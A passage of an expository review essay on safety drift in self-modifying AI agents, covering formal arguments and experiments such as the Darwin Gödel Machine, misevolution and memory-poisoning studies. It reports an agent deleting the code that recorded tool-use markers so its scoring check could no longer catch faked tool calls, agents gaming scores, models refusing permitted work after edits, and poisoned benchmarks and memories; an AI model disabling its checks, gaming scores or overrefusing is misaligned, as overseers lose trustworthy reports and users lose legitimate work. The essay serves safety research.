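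A measurement can also miss the change that matters. *Silent Collapse in Recursive Learning Systems* (2026) reports that when models were retrained on their own output, their predictions became less varied while standard validation scores at first stayed stable. *From Admission to Invariants* (2026) shows that a gate that only checks whether actions are permitted cannot detect drift among permitted actions. For example, a controller might at first release more water than the required minimum, then gradually cut back to exactly the minimum every hour. It would break no rule but would lose its safety margin. Detecting this drift requires a record of the original behavior, and the estimate of drift can be no more accurate than that record.

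The problem is harder if the judge learns along with the system. If both learn an incorrect limit of 12, the judge will measure a distance of 0 even though the system's goal floods the road. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) lists as an open problem how independent the judge must be for its verdicts to support a claim of safety.

### Does isolation make a system unsafe?

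If correcting drift requires a reference, a system cut off from the outside may be bound to deteriorate. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Devil Behind Moltbook* that a society of AI agents cannot keep evolving, remain completely isolated and stay safe all at once. They call this a trilemma.

They define safety by a reference distribution π*, which gives each possible output the probability it would have under an ideal standard of human safety. If P is the system's actual distribution, its divergence from the reference is

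D(π* ‖ P) = Σ π*(z) × log(π*(z) / P(z))

where the sum runs over all outputs z. Suppose the ideal is to refuse a certain dangerous request 99% of the time. A system that refuses 90% of the time has a divergence of 0.10 bits, and one that refuses half the time has a divergence of 0.92 bits.

In each round, the agents generate outputs, select some by their own criteria, and train on a sample of N. The system is isolated if, given its present state, its next state does not depend on π*. The data processing inequality then applies:

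I(π*; next state) ≤ I(π*; present state)

I stands for mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reveals about another. The inequality means that a system cannot learn more about π* just by processing what it already has.

But the inequality allows the information to stay the same. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) point out in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* that results of this kind set an upper limit and do not determine what happens below it. A system that stored an unaltered copy of the reference would lose no information. The copy would be part of its state, so the system would still be isolated by the paper's definition, and it could use the copy to filter its training data and check its successors. Nobody has a complete copy of π*, but a copy of the original model would preserve whatever the system knew about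 π* at the start.

The amount of information a controller carries about the reference also doesn't determine whether it is safe. Suppose the correct limit for the reservoir is either 9 or 10, with equal probability. A controller that always uses the correct limit carries one bit of information about it. A controller that always uses 9 carries none, yet it is safe in both cases. A controller that uses 10 when the correct limit is 9, and 9 when it is 10, also carries one bit, but it floods the road half the time.

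Wang and colleagues' conclusion that safety declines depends on a further assumption about training on finite samples. A behavior with probability p is missing from N outputs with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, which is 37% when p is 0.001 and N is 1,000. The assumption is that when neither the behavior nor anything similar appears in the sample, training reduces the behavior's expected probability by at least a fixed proportion, apart from a small error term. Rare safe behaviors would then tend to become less likely, and their probability would shift to unsafe behaviors or to more common safe ones.

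This may be true of many training methods, but it does not follow from isolation alone. Zenil and colleagues show that a model trained to imitate its own output would, with unlimited data, reproduce itself exactly. If each generation instead copies the frequencies in a sample of N outputs from the previous one, diversity falls on average by a fraction 1/N per generation, and eventually only one distinct output remains.

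Unsafe behaviors can disappear in this way too. If 1% of outputs are unsafe at the start, the expected share stays at 1% in every round, and the surviving output has a 99% chance of being safe. A system that gave the same harmless answer to everything would be useless but not dangerous, yet by the measure in *The Devil Behind Moltbook* it would have diverged enormously from the reference.

Wang and colleagues also ran two closed systems for 20 rounds, using agents based on Qwen3-8B, a small language model. In one, an agent wrote questions for a second agent, and each trained on the results. In the other, agents discussed topics and stored summaries in memory. They tested each round's agents on 50 harmful requests, using an automated attack designed to overcome refusals, and on 817 questions that measure truthfulness.

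In the question-writing system, the average harmfulness of the answers to the attacks rose from 3.6 to 4.1, on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5. The memory system lost its resistance to attack more slowly, but its truthfulness fell faster. These results show that closed loops can erode safety, but the experiment included no similar system that received outside corrections, so it cannot establish that isolation was the cause. The agents were already far from safe under attack at the beginning. A decline over 20 rounds also does not prove that every such system must decline.

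The paper's other evidence comes from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Wang and colleagues treat it as a closed society. They describe agents adopting an invented religion and joining a discussion of how to destroy civilisation. But Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, found that people were heavily involved. A security flaw let them post as any agent, and they could also prompt their own agents to post.

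Li looked for signs of human influence in the timing of posts, since agents left alone became active on a regular schedule. Of 9,838 accounts with enough posts to classify, 15.3% seemed autonomous and 54.8% seemed to be under human influence. None of the six viral phenomena Li traced began with a clearly autonomous agent. Timing is only indirect evidence about any one account, but Moltbook as a whole was plainly not isolated from human influence, so it is not evidence of what isolation does.

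One remedy that Wang and colleagues propose is to compare the agents with the original model at regular intervals and restore an earlier version if the agents have diverged too far. This requires a protected copy and a reliable comparison but no new information from outside, so it also counts against a strict trilemma.

### Outside information as correction

A stored copy can preserve a goal, but it also preserves any mistakes in it, as a layer that nobody can alter does. The copy may also give no guidance in situations the original system never faced, or after a new world model has replaced the terms the copy uses to describe the goal. New information can corrupt a system's goal, but the system also needs new information to correct mistakes it could not detect before.

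Zenil and colleagues analyze a simple form of such correction. In each round, a share α of the new model comes from a fixed outside reference and the rest from the old model. This multiplies the distance from the reference by 1 − α, so a share of 0.1 gives c = 0.9. The shares can shrink over time and still remove the whole error if their sum is infinite. Shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on leave 1% of the original error after 99 rounds, but shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on never remove more than half of it. If each model learns from a finite sample, the samples must also grow fast enough for random errors to become small compared with the corrections.

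Shrinking corrections are enough only if nothing keeps pushing the goal away. If every change adds an error of 0.02, and successive corrections remove 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on of the distance, the distance reaches about 1 after 100 changes and keeps growing. Steady drift therefore requires corrections that don't keep shrinking. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) concludes that nobody has established how little outside information is enough for practical systems.

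Fixed rules or an automatic checker can supply the correction instead of people. A chess program can train entirely on games against itself because the rules determine who won, and a proof checker can reject a bad proof. Both work because the system can influence the verdict only by playing better or finding a valid proof. If the controller could write the surveys it learned from, it could confirm its own mistakes.

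An independent signal can still be wrong. If the surveys put the limit 0.5 too high, the controller could end up 0.7 above the intended limit, with 0.5 from the surveys and 0.2 from its own drift. Corrections must also arrive often enough. If the operators remove a tenth of the error only once every ten changes, drift adds 0.2 between corrections instead of 0.02, and the upper bound on drift rises from 0.2 to 2.

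Making the controller respond more strongly would lower the ceiling but make forged corrections more harmful. One forged survey that gives the limit as 12 moves the controller's limit from 10 to 10.2 when c is 0.9, and from 10 to 11.8 when c is 0.1. A weaker response gives people time to discover the forgery, although enough forged surveys would still bring the limit close to 12. The operators could again reduce the danger by making the limit easier to lower than to raise.

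Correcting the stored goal may not undo the error's other effects. If a forged survey has led the controller to write a new release rule, deleting the survey leaves the rule in place. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, reviewed 683 papers and found little evidence on how to repair what a system has derived from unsafe information, or on whether it stays safe once it starts adapting again. A test straight after the repair might miss the faulty rule, which matters only in a wet month. The operators would need to trace every rule that depended on the survey, then keep testing the controller after it resumed learning.

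## What experiments with self-modifying language-model agents show

Today's self-modifying agents combine a language model with ordinary software, which holds their instructions, memories and tools and controls when the model runs. Most of them can rewrite only the software. To learn from experience, an agent might write a short lesson after each task and read the most relevant lessons before the next one. Some agents write new tools. Live-SWE-agent, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) reviews, does this while working on a problem. A smaller group changes the model's weights by training the model on tasks it invents. People usually still choose the tests, the scoring and the rule for selecting which version runs next.

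### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced Schmidhuber's proofs with tests, because they consider it impossible in practice to prove that most changes to an AI system are beneficial. Their machine starts with one coding agent and repeats this loop:

1. Choose a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
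2. Have the parent read the logs of its own test results and propose a new feature.
3. Have the parent write that feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. Test the new agent on programming tasks, and add it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

The language model, the tests and the rule for choosing parents stay fixed. The archive also accepts agents that score worse than their parents. The best agent had two such ancestors, so a gate that accepted only improvements would have blocked its line of descent.

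Over 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the agents' success rate rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a test of changes to existing Python software. A separate run raised the success rate from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The agents had given themselves more precise editing tools and learned to make several attempts and pick the best. These changes also helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model not used in the search, which solved 19% of SWE-bench tasks with the original software and 59.5% with the evolved software.

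Zhang and colleagues ran every agent in a sandbox with strict time limits and found no evidence of harmful behavior. They based this finding on monitoring the agents' performance and code changes, since the main runs scored the agents only on programming. A similar later system, *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), also had no dedicated safety audit.

A side experiment gave cause for concern because an agent disabled the check used to score it. The model sometimes wrote out an imaginary tool call and its result instead of using the tool. To detect this, the researchers had the software record markers whenever the agent really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. Over 150 rounds, one agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by methods such as removing invented results from the text. Another reached a perfect score after only two modifications by deleting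 the code that recorded the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone. It still invented tool calls, but the check could no longer detect them. The researchers had hidden the scoring code from the agents, and they found that this kind of cheating was more common when they left the code visible.

The self-modification removed the markers that the check relied on. A check that also required a marker after every real tool call would have detected the change. The museum's rule about diamonds failed in the same way, when a new world model left the agent with no diamonds to count.

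Later work changed how the search chooses parents and what the agents can rewrite. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues found that an agent's own score poorly predicts how good its descendants will be, so their search ranks agents by their descendants' scores. A safety gate faces a similar difficulty, because a successor that behaves well can still build successors that behave worse.

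In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let agents rewrite the procedure that proposes changes, part of which the Darwin Gödel Machine had kept fixed. Agents that evolved on reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots added a lasting memory and a record of which changes helped. When the researchers used these agents' procedure to improve agents that grade mathematics, the median score rose from 0 to 0.63 in 50 rounds, while it stayed at 0 with the original procedure. Some of this gain came from learning how to present an answer, because the initial zeros were partly due to answers in the wrong format. The researchers again kept the model and the tests fixed, and in the main experiments they also fixed the method for choosing which agents to modify. Agents never saw the final test tasks, but they could still have gamed the scores that guided their evolution.

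### When the rules change after the test

*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment much closer to the reservoir problem. The experiment starts with a program that satisfies a precise safety condition: the program may carry out a protected action only if the user has permission at that moment. The new information arrives only after the program has changed.

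The original program checks permission before every action. A faster version stores the result and checks again only when the version number of the user's access token changes. It passes every initial test. The service then introduces delegated permission, which depends on a grant made elsewhere. Someone can now withdraw the grant without changing the version number, so the faster program keeps acting after it has lost permission.

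Three language models each produced 24 series of edits to a program, with four rounds of editing before the rules changed. Under the new rules, 22 of the 24 programs edited by GPT-5.6 Sol were unsafe. Those edited by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to refuse permitted work instead, and those edited by Qwen3 Coder were still correct. The original program was correct in every case because it had never relied on the version number, whereas the edits had saved effort by relying on something that happened to be true at the time.

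The programs were easy to repair, but the repaired versions were not always selected. Another 48 series used components of existing systems, including the Darwin Gödel Machine. In 22 of them, selection by the old test scores kept an unsafe program through 100 rounds, although each archive contained a correct one. Selecting by new test results removed all 22 failures on the main tests, but independent tests, which combined events in new ways, still found six unsafe programs among the 48.

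A gate can also reject every unsafe proposal and still leave an unsafe program running. In 14 cases, the current program and both proposed replacements failed the tests. Keeping the current program left all 14 unsafe, while returning to the original program made all 14 safe. Repairs also worked better when they started from the original program. Of 42 faulty programs, 14 were still unsafe after six rounds of editing the faulty code, compared with one when the editor worked from the original.

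These safeguards did not prevent useful changes. In a longer study under unchanged rules, two methods ended with fully correct programs whose services cost over 43% less to run, not counting the cost of testing. One method applied the full tests from the start, and the other returned to an earlier version that passed the current tests. Where the rules did change, however, people supplied both the new rules and the tests for them. An agent that had to discover for itself that permission worked differently might act wrongly many times before it did.

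### Safety after harmless experience

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, asked whether an agent becomes less safe when all its experience comes from harmless tasks. They tested seven language models without changing their weights. In one experiment, agents worked through 106 ordinary web tasks and stored lessons from them. The researchers then gave them 100 harmful browser tasks and measured how many they carried out, in per cent:

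| Model | Before | With stored lessons | With longer instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The last column is a control for prompt length, since long prompts can make models less reliable. The researchers removed the lessons and lengthened the instructions by the same amount. Harmful behavior stayed close to its original level, which suggests that the content of the lessons caused most of the increase.

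In another experiment, agents used a fixed collection of lessons drawn from 812 web tasks or 269 household tasks. The success rate of harmful requests rose for all seven models on all three safety tests, by between 1.8 and 14 percentage points. Giving an agent more lessons at a time made it less safe, even though each lesson was harmless. Zhao and colleagues explain that the lessons describe how to complete tasks but not when to refuse them.

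Part of the increase occurred because the lessons helped the agent put its answers in the right format. In the household test, this was the main reason for between 18% and 39% of the cases, depending on the model, in which lessons turned a safe response into an unsafe one. The agent had previously been harmless because it was incompetent, so these cases don't show that its values changed.

The longest run lasted more than 800 steps but used only one model, Qwen3-32B. The success rate of harmful requests rose from about 52% to just over 55%, an increase of about 20 of the 657 test cases. The rate never returned to its starting level, but such a small rise in one run is weak evidence that safety keeps declining. The shorter runs suggest that the rate jumps early and then levels off.

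When Zhao and colleagues added to the agent's memory records of it refusing harmful tasks, harmful behavior rose much less, but the agent completed fewer harmless tasks. It needed to learn which requests to refuse, but it partly learned to refuse more often in general.

### Four ways to misevolve

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call self-change that leads to unintended harm "misevolution". They looked for it in agents that changed their memories, workflows, weights or tools.

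After a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds collecting strategies from ordinary software repairs in its memory, its refusal rate for requests to write harmful code fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the rate of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decisions raised the refusal rate to only 66.9%.

Changing the workflow had a similar effect on an agent based on Qwen2.5-72B. Its refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6% after 20 rounds of optimising the workflow for programming. The winning workflow produced three answers and chose the best. This step looked harmless but increased the harm, because the most detailed of three answers to a harmful request could be the most dangerous.

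Models that trained on tasks they had generated also became less safe. In 200-step runs with two 7-billion-parameter models, safety scores fell gradually, although the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. After self-training, one of these models answered safely 59.5% of the time. A short round of safety training raised this to 62.75%, still below its original level.

Memory can also cause a sudden change. In one simulation, a customer-service agent handled 100 rounds of requests, and the researchers gave it ten test questions every ten rounds. Its behavior was stable until round 60, when it became much less safe. Between rounds 50 and 60 it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then began to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings. Ten questions give only a rough measurement, but the case is evidence against assuming that every self-modification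 has a small effect. The ceiling on drift holds only if the error that one change can add is limited, and here one new memory changed how the agent handled many later requests.

### Inheriting another agent's drift

An agent that keeps its goal under direct pressure may still lose it after reading the history of an agent that has drifted from its goal. Earlier work had found that language-model agents could drift from a goal over long tasks when pushed towards a different one. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) describes tests of recent models in a simulation where agents trade shares for a fictional hedge fund and must maximise its profits. The models mostly resisted such pressure, but when given the history of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often continued in the same direction.

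A new version of an agent often inherits the old version's memory. If the old version has drifted from its goal, the new one may imitate the mistakes recorded in that memory, even if the new model would have kept the goal without it.

In a formal agent's expected-utility calculation, history changes the agent's beliefs but never its utility function. A language-model agent, by contrast, receives its goal and its history as text in the same prompt, so nothing guarantees that the history will affect only its beliefs. Designers can repeat the original goal or label the history as someone else's work, but the model may still imitate what it reads.

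### Attacks and ordinary drift

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Roesner and Kohno poisoned the benchmark of the system from *Hyperagents* with tasks that used self-signed certificates, which fail the usual check on a website's identity. In response, the agent added a permanent instruction to skip that check. Its successors inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless new tasks, even after further evolution on a clean benchmark.

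Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in 371 samples based on popular software projects and asked agents to turn the samples into tools. The most cautious of six models refused only 7.3% of them. In another test, the researchers wrote the agent's memories by hand so that harmful shortcuts appeared to have worked well in the past. The seven models they tested acted unsafely in 71.8% of cases on average with these memories, and never without them.

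Such experiments show that self-modification can make harm last, but not how often an agent drifts when nobody has planted anything harmful. Chen and colleagues point out that one successful path is enough to establish an attack, and they describe drift from an agent's own choice of useful updates as only a possible mechanism. The studies of agents learning from harmless experience are better evidence about ordinary drift, but they cover a few designs and mostly compare an agent before and after learning.

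Measuring ordinary drift requires a controlled comparison. Pu and colleagues recommend continuing two versions of a system side by side with equal budgets, and they discuss comparisons in which the procedure for making updates stays frozen and an outside test judges the results. Researchers could start three copies of an agent from the same state and give them the same ordinary tasks:

- The first may change itself and also revise how it makes later changes.
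- The second may change itself, but only by the original procedure.
- The third may not change at all.

The difference between the first and second copies would measure the effect of revising the procedure, and the difference between the second and third would measure the effect of self-modification. All three would need the same model and the same safety tests, and none of them could be able to see or edit the tests. The researchers would have to repeat the comparison many times, because a single memory, like the one about refunds, can determine a run's outcome.

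For changes to memory, the experiment by Zhao and colleagues comes close to comparing the second copy with the third. There is much less evidence about the first copy. Pu and colleagues found that studies of systems that reuse a revised improvement procedure focus more on gains in ability than on whether safety constraints survive or whether people can still intervene.

### Whether trained values carry over

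Even an agent whose weights never change will meet situations unlike those in its training. In May 2026, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic reported encouraging experiments with older Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why*. They trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and its own misbehavior on a test of fictional dilemmas fell almost to zero. Training on stories about AIs that behave well also helped, as did training on documents about the constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should act and why. Training on cases that resembled the test raised the test score but did not improve results on separate audits.

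Jack Lindsey of Anthropic is more pessimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some kinds of training generalized much better than others.

An agent that chooses its own training data by test scores will favour data that resembles the test, so it risks repeating the least successful method. But people designed the training in both accounts, so neither measures whether a model keeps good values when it trains itself.

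### Bearing on the formal question

The experiments neither confirm nor refute the theorem that a realistic agent will keep its goal, because none of these agents has an explicit utility function, calculates the expected utility of a rewrite, or proves anything about its successor. The theorem describes an agent that correctly predicts how each change will affect its later choices, and an agent that saves a lesson about handling refunds doesn't make that prediction.

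Most of the experiments don't test an invariant, because an invariant must hold before learning begins. In the browser test, agents with no experience carried out between 17% and 65% of the harmful tasks. The statement "the agent never carries out a harmful task" was therefore false from the start, so learning could make the failures more frequent but could not break an invariant.

The experiments also measure behavior, which isn't enough to identify an agent's goal. The customer-service agent may have come to value refunds for their own sake, which would mean that its values drifted. Or it may have wanted high ratings all along and correctly learned that refunds earned them, in which case its goal was wrong from the start. These problems call for different remedies, but the agent would behave the same way in both cases, so researchers can't tell from its unsafe answers alone which problem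 it has.

Experiments can refute a claim that a property always survives, since one counterexample is enough. The permission programs provide such counterexamples, and their safety condition is precise enough to consider what would have happened if the gate had required a proof that each edit was safe under the original rules. If the shortcut was correct under those rules, as the tests suggested, the gate would have accepted it, and the program would still have become unsafe when delegated permission was introduced. The original program stayed safe because its safety did not depend on how the service recorded a withdrawn permission. A gate could favor such programs by also counting the assumptions each proof uses, but this would mean giving up some of the savings that made the edits attractive.
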